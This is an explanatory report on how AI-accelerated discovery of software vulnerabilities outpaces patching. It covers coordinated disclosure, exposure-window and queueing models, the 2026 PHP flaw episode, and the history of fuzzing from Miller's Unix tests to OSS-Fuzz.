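# The gap between finding and fixing software flaws as AI capabilities advance

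## What the gap between finding and fixing is

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to do something the software's owner did not allow. For decades, experts found flaws slowly, by reading code by hand or sorting through the many false alarms from automatic tools. AI models now find flaws in large numbers. Fixing them takes longer, because someone has to check each finding, write a correction, publish it and get it onto every machine that runs the software. The gap between those two rates raises the question of whether a model that is good at finding flaws can make software less safe for a time, even if it makes software safer in the end.

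It is not obvious whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI that finds software flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) observes that an ability that lets an attacker discover vulnerabilities quickly also lets a defender find and patch them first. Much depends on who finds a flaw first and how long the repair takes.

### From mistake to installed fix

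In an invented example, a small open-source library for opening image files has two volunteer maintainers, the people responsible for the project. In 2014 one of them adds code that reads an image's size from the file and copies that many bytes into memory without checking that they fit. Nobody notices the flaw for twelve years, but an attacker who did could use an image file with a false size to overwrite neighbouring memory and run commands on any server that opens the file.

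On 2 March 2026 a security researcher has an AI model read the library, and the model identifies the faulty line. She builds a file that crashes the program, to prove the flaw is real, and sends it privately to the maintainers. They triage the report by reproducing the crash, judging how serious it is and working out whether the fault is in their code or someone else's. Then they write a patch (a change that removes the flaw), test that ordinary images still open, and adapt the patch to the older versions they support. They release it on 29 May. A hospital that uses the library installs the patch on 30 June, so its servers have the flaw until then.

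In coordinated disclosure, the finder first reports the flaw only to the maintainers, and publishes the details once a fix is out or a deadline has passed, usually 90 days after the report. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI in vulnerability research, points out that this practice assumes discoveries are so rare that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw while the maintainers work on a fix.

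AI has sped up some of these stages much more than others. Lbath and colleagues rated AI systems by how much of each task they left to a human, and counted a result only if most of what the system delivered was correct. By that standard, AI agents found and proved flaws in real software without human intervention from about June 2025, and wrote and checked patches from October 2025. Discovery matched the precision of human experts in August 2025, but patching didn't until September 2026, though the later date probably partly reflects how rarely anyone reports whether patches were correct.

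The whole process has not become quicker so far, although it should have if writing the patch were the slow stage. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws to vendors and records the dates, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to released fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

People still do much of the work before and after the patch. PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors to triage reports. Daubois explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (2026) that a team member must read each report and try to reproduce it before it gets a verdict. Installation can be even slower. When PHP shipped an emergency fix in October 2026, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to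 get the package and how to confirm it was installed, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). In large companies, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

### The exposure window

The exposure window is the time when attackers can use a flaw against a system that still lacks the fix. Suppose a criminal using his own model independently finds the image flaw on 20 March and has a working exploit, a reliable method of attack, by 27 March. The hospital's window runs from 27 March to 30 June, which is 95 days. For the first 63 days the flaw is a zero-day, meaning that attackers can use it before any patch exists. After the patch is released on 29 May, the flaw becomes an n-day, meaning that the patch is public but the hospital has not installed it.

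Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, writes the same quantity as a formula:

Ω = max(0, T − δ/m)

Here T is the time from discovery to completed repair, δ is the time from discovery to a reliable exploit, and m is the factor by which AI speeds up the attacker. For the hospital, T is 120 days and the exploit took 25 days, so the window is 95 days. If a better model let the criminal finish in 5 days, the window would grow to 115 days, even though the defenders were no slower. The window is zero if the repair is complete before the exploit works.

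Events at PHP in 2026 came close to this pattern. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had found signs of a flaw in 2024. Nobody then knew how to use it to run an attacker's code, and the candidate fixes risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses, so work stalled and restarted for months. Then researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits with some help from AI, and on 11 August they reported that flaw and a related one. OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. According to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (PHP Foundation, 2026), the better-documented flaw occurred when a request hit PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, which could leave behind half-built internal data that PHP later treated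 as valid.

The patches came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and well within the customary 90. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and that mass activity began shortly after the release. The attacker of 17 October may have found the flaw alone or heard of it from one of the many people preparing the fix. Public rumours started only about two days after that attack, so the dates fit either explanation. But several defenders found the flaw independently within weeks, so an attacker could have done the same.

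Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, judged that defenders had largely averted a feared wave of mass website hacks, although by 27 October the US cybersecurity agency CISA and outside researchers had confirmed some successful attacks. The PHP project patches only version 8.2 and later, so the gap between finding and fixing has no set end for operators on older versions. At least 758,000 internet addresses were running versions that no longer get updates.

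### How attackers learn of a flaw

Discovering a flaw does no harm unless an attacker also finds it, or learns of it from a leaked report or from the patch. If the criminal had never learned of the image flaw, the hospital would not have been harmed in the 120 days between the researcher's discovery and the hospital's update, just as it was not harmed in the twelve years before the discovery.

Independent rediscovery of software flaws used to look rare. A 2017 estimate cited by Lbath and colleagues is that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day disclosure period is roughly 1.4%. But human experts and older tools did the searching then, and the estimate probably understates the risk now that many people can point similar models at the same code. The maintainers of Linux already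 ask finders to treat any bug found with a language model as public.

The patch is the other main route, because it shows which lines changed and so where the mistake was. Starting from public patches, Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview wrote exploits for browser engines within hours. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only what was public at each release. During the PHP episode, the security firm Chainguard published software containing the fix hours early, and the PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. When a defender finds and fixes a flaw, the patch therefore protects people who update quickly but, for a while, puts those who don't at greater risk.

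### Two reasons why fixes fall behind

Fixes can lag behind discoveries because models are worse at repairing flaws than at finding them, or because people cannot keep up with the reports. The skill gap is the difference between how often a model finds flaws and how often it correctly repairs them. If a model finds 90 of 100 flaws in a test and correctly repairs 60, the skill gap is 30 percentage points. The capacity gap is the difference between how many real flaws are reported and how many people and institutions can fix in the same time. A project that receives 100 valid reports a month and can review, test and ship 20 fixes has a capacity gap of 80 a month. Most of that gap would remain even if every report came with a perfect patch, because people would still have to review, test and ship the patches.

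These gaps need different remedies. Better training in repair and better automatic checks on patches would narrow a skill gap, and a developer could also hold back a model's ability to find flaws until its ability to fix them catches up. These measures do little for two volunteers who have more reports than they can handle. They need money, colleagues, fewer and better-checked reports, and users whose software updates itself. The gaps still interact, because skill at repair affects whether patches save maintainers time or waste it with subtle errors.

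Which of them matters more is an open question. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that capacity does. Research systems reportedly produce plausible patches for over 80% of flaws on some benchmarks, but the expensive parts of a repair are the risk of breaking something, adapting the fix to older versions, scheduling releases and waiting for customers to upgrade. The paper concedes that this is an argument and not a measurement, because no breakdown of repair costs has been published. The stalled PHP fix supports the argument only in part. A shortage of people held it up, but so did a design problem that a more skilled repairer, human or machine, might have solved.

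Some evidence also counts against a general capacity gap. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines vendors in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. If these vendors had been overwhelmed by their own new findings, they should have become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported. The paper found no such slowdown, and its estimates rule out one of more than about 13% relative to other vendors. The estimates cover only flaws that vendors have already fixed and disclosed, so they could miss a growing backlog of unfixed ones. Large vendors are also not typical. Lbath and colleagues found that only 5 to 26% of reports sent in bulk to outside maintainers had led to a fix, though shares that low also occurred before language models. The capacity gap seems likely to be real for many open-source projects and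 small or absent for the best-funded companies.

### When a new model opens a harmful window

A capability transition is the period after a new model sharply increases how fast flaws are found and before the rest of the system has adjusted. Faghani distinguishes a temporary shock, in which better tools work through a large backlog of old flaws, from the lasting pressure of new flaws programmers keep adding.

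The difference affects how long the problem lasts. A project might be able to fix six flaws a month and normally receive reports of five. If a new model raises that to 20 a month for a year, the project is left with a backlog of 168 flaws that defenders know about but have not fixed. If reports then fall to four a month, the project can clear two flaws from the backlog each month and needs seven years to finish. If reports settle at eight a month, it never clears the backlog without more capacity.

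Even a large backlog of unfixed flaws does harm only if attackers get the capability, fixes lag behind the attackers, and the flaws are worth attacking.

Attackers may get the capability later than defenders. Open-weight models match the scores of closed ones on security benchmarks about eight months later, so a developer that restricts a model's release can give defenders a head start of roughly that length. Whether fixes lag depends on what defenders do in that time. A flaw repaired within 120 days, like the one in the image library, would be gone before attackers had an equivalent model, but a flaw that stayed in the backlog for a year would still be there when they got one.

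The third condition is easy to overlook. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) that attackers make economic choices, and that cheaper discovery does not lead directly to more attacks. In the Verizon breach data they cite, attackers exploited a vulnerability in 20% of cases and abused login credentials in 22%, and known flaws remain central to the exploitation that companies see. A criminal who can log in with a stolen password has little use for a new zero-day. But which flaws are worth attacking can change. The PHP flaw of 2024 looked harmless until somebody built an exploit for it, and AI lowers the cost of trying to build one.

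No single kind of evidence covers all three conditions. Mathematical models show which quantities determine whether a backlog grows, but modelers often have to assume the values. The history of fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it huge numbers of malformed inputs, shows what happened when one kind of discovery became easier, though fuzzers do not write patches. Repair experiments can isolate the skill gap, but Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmarks overstate ability when a model has trained on the test material and understate it when testers fail to draw out what the model can do. Data on patch timing describe the real process but tend to miss flaws that nobody has fixed. The 2026 counts of flaws found and fixed are large, but few records name the tool behind a finding, so AI's share is uncertain. Attack data come closest to measuring harm but are the hardest to interpret. If attacks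 do not speed up, defenders may have absorbed the extra findings, or attackers may not yet be using these models at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. Release decisions show what companies chose to do, but not what would have happened otherwise.

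## Models of when faster discovery does harm

Long before AI could find software flaws, security researchers debated whether finding them makes software safer. They disagreed about how many flaws a program still contains and how often two people find the same one. Newer models add the speed of repair, and their results differ mainly because of different assumptions about attackers.

### The older dispute

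*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) tracks three flaws through incident reports collected from 1996 to 1999 by the CERT Coordination Center, a US security response team. One was in phf, a program that came with common web servers and let visitors search a staff directory. The flaw's discoverer published the details in February 1996, and instructions for fixing it followed within weeks. An attack script appeared in June. Reported break-ins rose sharply only in August and continued until November 1998.

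In all three cases, a patch was available at least a month before sites reported break-ins. Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automating an attack drove the surge in break-ins more than publishing the flaw did, because a script let people with little skill attack. Prompt patching would have prevented almost all the reported break-ins. But they chose the three flaws with the most incidents, so their cases show how much harm slow patching can do, and ordinary flaws may cause far less.

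If attackers mostly use flaws that somebody else has published, a defender who finds a flaw may set off the attacks he hoped to prevent. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turned this worry into a calculation. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If she reports it, the vendor releases a patch, attackers learn of the flaw from the announcement, and they attack everyone who is slow to update. Call the damage from these public attacks P. If she keeps quiet, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, which happens with probability p. In that case there is a period of secret attacks, with damage S, and then the public attacks follow anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

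p × (S + P) > P

If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, p must exceed 80%. The rule favours reporting in one respect, because it treats anyone who rediscovers the flaw as an attacker.

The value of p depends on how many flaws the program has. If people will find 50 of a program's 100 flaws during its lifetime, there is roughly an even chance that someone else will find any particular one. If they find 50 out of 100,000, two people will almost never find the same one. Nobody can count hidden flaws, so Rescorla looked for signs that flaws were running out. He found no reliable fall in the rate of discovery as Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0 aged. Even with assumptions that exaggerated how fast the flaws ran out, he estimated that people took at least about 2.5 years to find half of them.

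Even if somebody will find every flaw eventually, reporting one today brings the public attacks forward, and most people would rather suffer a given loss later. Rescorla discounted future damage by 3 to 12% a year. Reporting then did more good than harm only if a period of secret attacks would raise the total damage by at least 12% at the lower discount rate, or about 52% at the higher one. He thought increases that large were unlikely and concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort going into finding flaws. But he limited the argument to routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, and accepted that research into automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

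Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, replied with better data. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual effort into security, and traced each flaw through the source code's history to find when a programmer had introduced it. Reports of flaws that predated the 7.5-year study fell from 58 in its first half to 28 in its second. Using the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data well, they estimated that people had found about 68% of these old flaws by the end of the study. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

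The two studies' results were closer than their conclusions suggest. The old OpenBSD flaws had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, close to the 2.5 years in Rescorla's most favourable estimate. Neither study could correct for how hard people were searching, so a fall in reports might partly reflect a loss of interest. Human searchers probably do use up the flaws in old code, but slowly. If AI made everyone search ten times as fast, a half-life of 2.5 years would shrink to three months, and both attackers and defenders would be much more likely to find any given flaw while the software was still in use.

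### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla called independent rediscovery an open question in a mailing-list exchange in June 2004. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, tried to measure how often it happens using Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credit several people for one flaw. He contacted finders or read their public reports to rule out collaboration. Of 182 flaws with a credited finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent finders.

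This is probably an undercount. A second finder could be counted only while Microsoft was still working on the patch, which usually took less than three months, and Microsoft may not have credited everyone. Attackers who found the same flaws would not have reported them. The result refutes only Rescorla's extreme case, in which the supply of flaws never shrinks and rediscovery almost never happens, though Ozment took it as a refutation of Rescorla in general. Rescorla's own curve for slow depletion gives a 6% chance of rediscovery within three months and 8% within four, about what Ozment found.

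The age of the software may matter too. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes a model of the zero-day market in which the flaws that attackers and defenders found overlapped by 9% in young software and by only 0.8% in mature software. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street*, which describes the same project, concludes that paying for better discovery tools depletes attackers' stockpiles more efficiently than paying for individual flaws. These percentages come from a model, so they are weaker evidence than Ozment's count.

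Ozment also suggested that people find the same flaws because they use similar tools, look at the small part of a program that matters for security, and all hunt for a new type of flaw once somebody has described it. All three reasons apply to people who search with similar AI models, although different instructions and random variation in a model's output will still lead them to some different flaws.

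More overlap between the flaws that defenders and attackers find would reverse Rescorla's conclusion. If the chance that an attacker will ever rediscover a flaw is 8%, reporting it reduces damage only if secret attacks would be more than 11 times as harmful as public ones. At 50%, secret attacks need only be as harmful as public ones, and at 90%, only a ninth as harmful. High overlap therefore makes it more useful for defenders to look for flaws, but also more dangerous to leave known flaws unfixed, because an attacker will probably find them soon.

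### More searching by both sides

Rescorla considered one flaw and one researcher. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, considered what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their model of attacks that use undiscovered flaws, extra investment favours attackers while total investment is low and defenders once it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that this is partly because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has not found and fixed, so the defender has to find them all.

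When attackers and defenders both get better at finding flaws, a program can become less safe before it becomes much safer. In a simplified example, a program has 100 flaws, each side has the same independent chance of finding any one of them, and defenders immediately fix whatever they find. If the chance is 10%, attackers find 10 flaws on average and defenders have already fixed one of those, which leaves nine to attack. At 50%, attackers find 50 and defenders have fixed half of them, which leaves 25. At 90%, nine are left, and at 99%, about one is left.

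The improvement depends on defenders fixing the flaws they find. If they fix only a fifth of them, attackers have about 10 usable flaws when each side finds 10%, 45 at 50% and 74 at 90%. In this example, if defenders fix less than half of the flaws they find, the number open to attack keeps rising however good the search becomes. A large enough gap between defenders' capacity to find flaws and their capacity to fix them could therefore keep better search from ever favouring defenders.

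Assuming that attackers and defenders search independently is also pessimistic. If both sides find the same flaws, defenders who fix them all immediately leave attackers none to exploit. But immediate repair is unrealistic, so the model has to include repair speed.

### When reports arrive faster than fixes

Faghani treats repair as a queue of reports waiting for a limited number of people. The model needs five quantities:

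- U is the number of hidden flaws.
- λ is the share of them that people would find each week without AI.
- k is the acceleration factor, the number of times faster that people find flaws with AI.
- θ is the usable share, the fraction of findings that are real and worth acting on.
- μ is the repair capacity, the number of flaws that people can fix in a week.

People find kλU flaws a week with AI. Some of these findings are false or unimportant, so the number that joins the queue is θkλU. The backlog starts to grow if this number is larger than μ. Solving for k gives the critical acceleration, above which repair falls behind:

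critical k = μ / (θλU)

Suppose a large software company has 1,000 hidden flaws in its products. Without AI, its staff and outside researchers find 1% of them a week, and 80% of their reports are usable. That makes eight usable reports a week, and the company can fix 15. The critical k is 15 divided by 8, or 1.875, so a tool that speeds up discovery by less than that factor causes no backlog.

With a model that finds flaws ten times as fast, 80 usable reports arrive per week at first. The number falls as the hidden flaws run out, and around week 17 it drops to the 15 that the company can fix each week. The backlog peaks then at about 400 flaws and clears around week 53. If the company had doubled its capacity to 30 fixes a week, the backlog would have peaked at about 206 and cleared around week 24. The total time that flaws spend in the backlog would have fallen by three quarters, from about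 13,400 flaw-weeks to 3,300.

Passing the critical k can do little harm. At k = 2, just above the threshold, the backlog never exceeds two flaws, because the hidden supply shrinks almost at once. Raising k from 10 to 20 increases the peak backlog from about 400 flaws to about 550 but hardly changes when it clears. The company has 800 usable flaws to fix at 15 a week, which takes about 53 weeks however quickly it learns of them.

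### Why a backlog is not the same as harm

Faghani's measure of exposure counts only flaws in the backlog. It omits hidden flaws, even though attackers could find them too, so it makes discovery look worse than it is.

After 17 weeks at k = 10, the company in the example has about 545 usable flaws, of which about 400 are known and 146 are hidden. Without AI it would have had no backlog, but about 675 usable flaws would have been hidden. Faster discovery has left the software with fewer flaws, although more of them are known to somebody. By week 53 the software has about five flaws with AI, compared with 470 without it.

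In week 17, the company faces more danger than it would have without the faster search if a hidden flaw is less than about 75% as likely as a known one to lead to an attack. Over the first 53 weeks as a whole, the break-even figure is about 54%. It falls further the longer the software stays in use, because without AI some flaws would never be found and would remain a danger year after year.

The company's own discoveries add to the danger only if a leak or a patch reveals them to attackers. Attackers who get a similar model are a separate cause of harm. They make the hidden flaws more dangerous too, so every flaw the company finds and fixes first is a gain.

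### A steady supply of new flaws

The example has so far assumed that the company writes no new code, but in practice programmers keep adding flaws. As AI finds flaws faster, the supply of hidden flaws shrinks until the number found each week equals the number that programmers add. From then on, usable reports arrive at θ times the rate at which programmers add flaws, and the acceleration factor k no longer affects that rate.

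The company starts in balance if its programmers add 10 flaws a week, because 1% of 1,000 is also 10. The table shows what happens at k = 10 when programmers add flaws at different rates.

| New flaws a week | Fixes a week | Largest backlog | Backlog clears after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | about 400, in week 17 | 53 weeks |
| 0 | 30 | about 206, in week 10 | 24 weeks |
| 10 | 15 | about 487, in week 23 | 103 weeks |
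| 20 | 15 | no limit | never |
| 20 | 30 | about 287, in week 15 | 45 weeks |

With 20 new flaws a week, the company still receives 16 usable reports a week after the old flaws are gone. It can fix 15 a week, so the backlog passes 600 within the first year and then grows by about one flaw a week if nothing else changes.

The root cause of that permanent backlog is that programmers add flaws faster than the company can remove them, which slow discovery had hidden. Without AI, reports would rise more slowly as undiscovered flaws accumulated, but they would still exceed the company's capacity after about four years. Slowing the search therefore only postpones the problem, and the lasting remedies are to add fewer flaws or fix more of them.

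The size of the temporary backlog depends on how suddenly k rises. A company can avoid much of the backlog if it gets access to a new model in stages, or if it has already hired people to fix flaws when the reports arrive.

### Faghani's simulation

The queue describes one organisation's backlog. To study how break-ins spread, Faghani simulated 260 connected systems over 70 time steps, with acceleration factors from 1 to 10. Each system had its own stock of hidden flaws and repair capacity, and the strength of each connection determined how easily a break-in could spread along it.

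As the backlog grows in the simulated network, unfixed flaws make a system easier to break into, both directly and from a neighbour that attackers already control. Too many reports also make triage worse, so urgent flaws wait behind trivial ones. In the formula for this effect, if reports arrive twice as fast as people can triage them and the sensitivity setting is 1, the quality of triage halves and the measured exposure doubles.

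Backlog and compromise both rose with k, as the model's structure more or less guarantees. Faghani's comparison of two defences, at k = 8 in a network with a few highly connected hubs, is more informative. One defence doubled repair capacity. The other was segmentation, which limits the connections between systems and in this case weakened them by 60%.

| Defence | Unfixed flaws per system | Compromised share, weighted by importance |
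|---|---|---|
| Doubled repair capacity | 0.330 | 0.657 |
| Segmentation | 0.883 | 0.828 |
| Both | 0.343 | 0.623 |

The paper's abstract states that in networks with hubs, segmentation can limit the spread of a compromise more effectively than faster repair alone. These results suggest the opposite, because doubling repair capacity left a much smaller share of the network compromised than segmentation did. Adding segmentation to doubled repair brought only a small further gain. The size of the largest connected group of compromised systems, a more direct measure of spread, gives the same ranking, at 0.838 with no defence, 0.790 with segmentation and 0.587 with doubled repair.

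The simulation is still a poor guide to what a real organisation should buy. Under all three defences, attackers gained control of a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within about two and a half of the 70 time steps. With segmentation alone, they ended up controlling 83% of it even though the average system had less than one unfixed flaw. Segmentation might do better against slower attackers, who would depend more on moving from one system to the next. Faghani describes the simulation as synthetic and recommends calibrating it with real data.

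### When AI speeds up both sides

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models software flaws as a queue in which each flaw remains until defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. In the paper's basic example, five flaws appear per unit of time, defenders can patch up to 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06.

They then quadrupled the speed of flaw arrivals, patching and attacks. The typical number of open flaws did not change, but attackers exploited 8.24 flaws per unit of time, exactly four times as many as before. When only flaw arrivals and attacks sped up, attackers exploited 13.23 per unit of time, more than six times the original number.

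These exploit rates seem too low. In a steady state, attackers must exploit every flaw that defenders do not patch. If 20 flaws arrive and defenders can patch at most 2.5, attackers must exploit at least 17.5. The same arithmetic gives minimums of 2.5 for the original case and 10 for equal acceleration, so the order of the three cases does not change.

The paper's introduction describes the growth under equal acceleration as more than proportional, but in the example it is exactly proportional, since attackers exploit 41% of the flaws in both cases. The growth follows from the assumption that four times as many flaws keep arriving. If AI only speeds up the discovery of a fixed stock of old flaws, the same number of exploits happens in a quarter of the time. That would still strain the people who respond to attacks, but it would not increase the total number of attacks. The total rises if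 AI leads programmers to add more flaws, or uncovers flaws that nobody would otherwise have found while the software was in use.

Of the researchers whose models appear here, only Yun and colleagues compared theirs with real repairs. They took the discovery and patch dates of 4,410 flaws in 260 projects between 2016 and 2024 from ARVO, a dataset of flaws from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service for open-source projects. They divided the period into stretches with similar conditions and fitted the queue to each one. The simulated backlog matched the real one almost as closely as a backlog simulated with delays drawn at random from the data.

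The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because each stretch had its own settings. The more useful finding is that repair times had a heavy tail, meaning very long delays were much more common than a standard queueing model would predict. The paper proves that with such delays, the backlog recovers slowly from a surge. In an ordinary queue, the effect of a surge shrinks by a constant proportion every week, but with a heavy tail, waiting four times as long can reduce it by only half. The clearing times in the worked example are therefore probably too optimistic, because the company there fixes exactly 15 flaws every week and none of them is unusually difficult.

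The ARVO data contain no attacks, so they support the repair half of the model but do not test the exploit rates. Yun and colleagues also report that a learning algorithm could cut the average number of open flaws by over 90% with the same total budget, by shifting effort to the times when it was most needed. Their simulation puts all the projects into a single queue, as if a maintainer of one project could fix any other, so volunteers who know only their own code could not achieve a reduction close to that size.

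*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Faghani's result. In its model, too little discovery can be the problem, because attackers may be using a flaw before defenders know it exists. Each attacker working on a flaw attracts others, as when people share a method, and leaves after exploiting it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the group of attackers grows more slowly than both the rate at which defenders discover a flaw and their spare repair capacity, which is the patching rate minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

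In the starting case, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25, and spare repair capacity is 0.20. Both defensive rates exceed attacker growth, and the average flaw leads to 34 exploits. Cosandal and colleagues then assumed that AI doubles how strongly each flaw attracts attackers, as well as the speed of discovery and patching. Spare repair capacity rises to 1.20 and discovery to 0.50, but attacker growth rises to 0.55. Because attacker growth now exceeds the discovery rate, the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite. Most flaws would still attract few attacks, but a few would stay undiscovered for so long that enormous numbers of attackers would gather around them, and these few make the average infinite.

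Equal acceleration helps the attackers here because Cosandal and colleagues held constant the rate at which attackers finish and leave. Attacker growth is the arrival rate minus this leaving rate. AI doubled the arrival rate from 0.4 to 0.8, but the leaving rate stayed at 0.25, so growth more than tripled. An attacker with better AI would presumably finish sooner too. If the leaving rate also doubles, the same formula gives an average of about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far fewer than the original 34. Whether equal acceleration greatly increases or greatly reduces exploitation therefore depends on the debatable assumption that the leaving rate stays the same.

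Endless growth in the number of attackers also fits poorly with the historical record. In the three cases that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, break-ins rose, peaked and then declined over months or years. In a second version of their model, Cosandal and colleagues have attackers lose interest over time, and the average stays finite.

Their advice on dividing a fixed budget depends less on how attackers behave. Defenders do best when the rate of discovery equals their spare repair capacity. An organisation with more reports than it can handle should put its next dollar into repair, as Faghani's model also implies. An organisation with idle repair staff should look for more flaws, because attackers may already be using ones it has not found. The two papers disagree mainly about which of these situations AI will create, and the answer could differ between organisations.

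### Which values researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some of the quantities in these models. Ozment counted rediscoveries at Microsoft, Ozment and Schechter tracked the decline of old flaws in OpenBSD, and Yun and colleagues fitted a model to repair delays in open-source projects. These measurements all cover flaws found by people or older automatic tools.

The acceleration factor k has no standard measure. Faghani suggests that an organisation could estimate k by comparing the number of findings before and after it adopts AI testing, and estimate its repair capacity from records of how fast it closes reports. The Shostack + Friends Blog calls for a public measure, such as the number of flaws a model finds per watt on a standard chipset, because a surge in findings might otherwise reflect only more spending on the search.

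Comparing hidden and known flaws is harder because it requires data on which flaws attackers use and when they learned of them, and attackers have no reason to provide it. In the worked example, the resulting ratio alone determines whether a backlog of 400 flaws marks a dangerous period or is a sign of progress.

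## What happened when fuzzing made bugs cheap to find

Fuzzing feeds a program malformed inputs to make it fail. It is the closest earlier case of automatic discovery arriving before automatic repair, because a fuzzer finds bugs without fixing them. Google's fuzzing services publicly record when they reported each bug and when developers fixed it, which provides real data on repair rates and backlogs. Fuzzers find all kinds of programming mistakes, only some of which an attacker could use.

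### How a fuzzer works

The first fuzzers sent programs random characters. Most programs reject random input almost at once, so it tests little of their code. Suppose the image library from the earlier example checks that every file begins with four particular bytes. A random file would pass that check about once in 4.3 billion tries.

Coverage-guided fuzzers get around this by watching which parts of the program each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure, which for the image library would go like this:

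1. Start with a pool of sample files, such as a few ordinary images.
2. Pick one and change it slightly, for example by flipping a bit.
3. Run the library on the changed file and record which code runs.
4. If the library fails, save the file and report it.
5. If the file reached code that no earlier file had reached, add it to the pool.

If the library compares the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte gets the file one step further through the check. The fuzzer keeps that file and works on the next byte, so finding all four by trying random values takes about 1,000 attempts on average instead of billions.

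A fuzzer also has to detect when something goes wrong. A program that writes a few bytes past the end of its memory block may keep running normally. AddressSanitizer, a tool from 2012, surrounds each block with forbidden zones and checks every access, so the program stops at the first bad one. Similar tools catch other mistakes, such as reading memory before anything has been stored there. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has its own versions, which *SyzScope* (2021) describes.

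A fuzzer produces an input that makes the program fail and a record of where it failed. Somebody still has to find the cause, judge how serious the bug is and write the patch. A fuzzer therefore has the largest possible gap between skill at finding bugs and skill at fixing them.

### Bugs that survived for five years

Fuzzing began as a project Barton Miller assigned to his graduate class in autumn 1988, according to the University of Wisconsin's page on the work. In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990), Miller, Fredriksen and So reported that they could crash 25 to 33% of the utility programs on every version of Unix they tested.

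*Fuzz Revisited* (Miller, Koski and colleagues, 1995) repeated the 1990 tests with the same random inputs and some new ones. Among the three commercial systems tested both times, the share of programs that crashed or hung fell from 29% to 23% on SunOS, from 33% to 18% on HP-UX and from 24% to 20% on AIX. But about 40% of the bugs reported in 1990 were still there in exactly the same form.

Vendors had a lot of help available. The Wisconsin team had given away its tools, the inputs that caused the crashes, and the file and line number of each mistake it had traced. People had downloaded more than 2,000 copies. Many of the repairs would have been small, such as making a loop stop at the end of an array.

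Free software failed less often, with rates of 6% for GNU programs and 9% for those on Linux, compared with an average of 23% on the seven commercial systems. Miller and colleagues suggested that a GNU program usually had a named person who answered bug reports, while a large company offered an anonymous address and might take a year to release a fix. They also thought that basic utilities brought companies little prestige. These are guesses, and the commercial vendors had more software and more old versions to support. Still, a lack of information or technical skill can't explain why so many simple bugs survived for five years.

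Other systems were no more reliable. Miller and Cooksey later recalled in *Fuzz MacOS* that, in tests from 2000, random mouse and keyboard events crashed or hung at least 45% of the Windows programs the Wisconsin group tried.

### From a class project to a public service

Microsoft went on to fuzz its own products before releasing them. Its in-house tool SAGE ran a program on a valid file, recorded the condition at each branch in the code, and used a mathematical solver to create a file that would make the program take a different branch. SAGE's developers credited it with about a third of the bugs that file fuzzing found while Windows 7 was in development. Microsoft owned the code and employed the people who could fix it. When they fixed a bug in new code before release, it never exposed a customer.

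In 2013 Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free coverage-guided fuzzer that needed little preparation. Anyone, including attackers, could then run a good fuzzer. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run AFL and similar tools continuously on important open-source projects.

A project that joins OSS-Fuzz writes small test functions that pass the fuzzer's data to the project's code. Google's machines then build each new version and fuzz it. When they find a failure, they check whether it duplicates an earlier one, cut the input down to the part that triggers it, and work out which range of changes introduced the bug. The report goes only to the project at first. OSS-Fuzz publishes it 30 days after a fix or 90 days after the report, whichever comes first.

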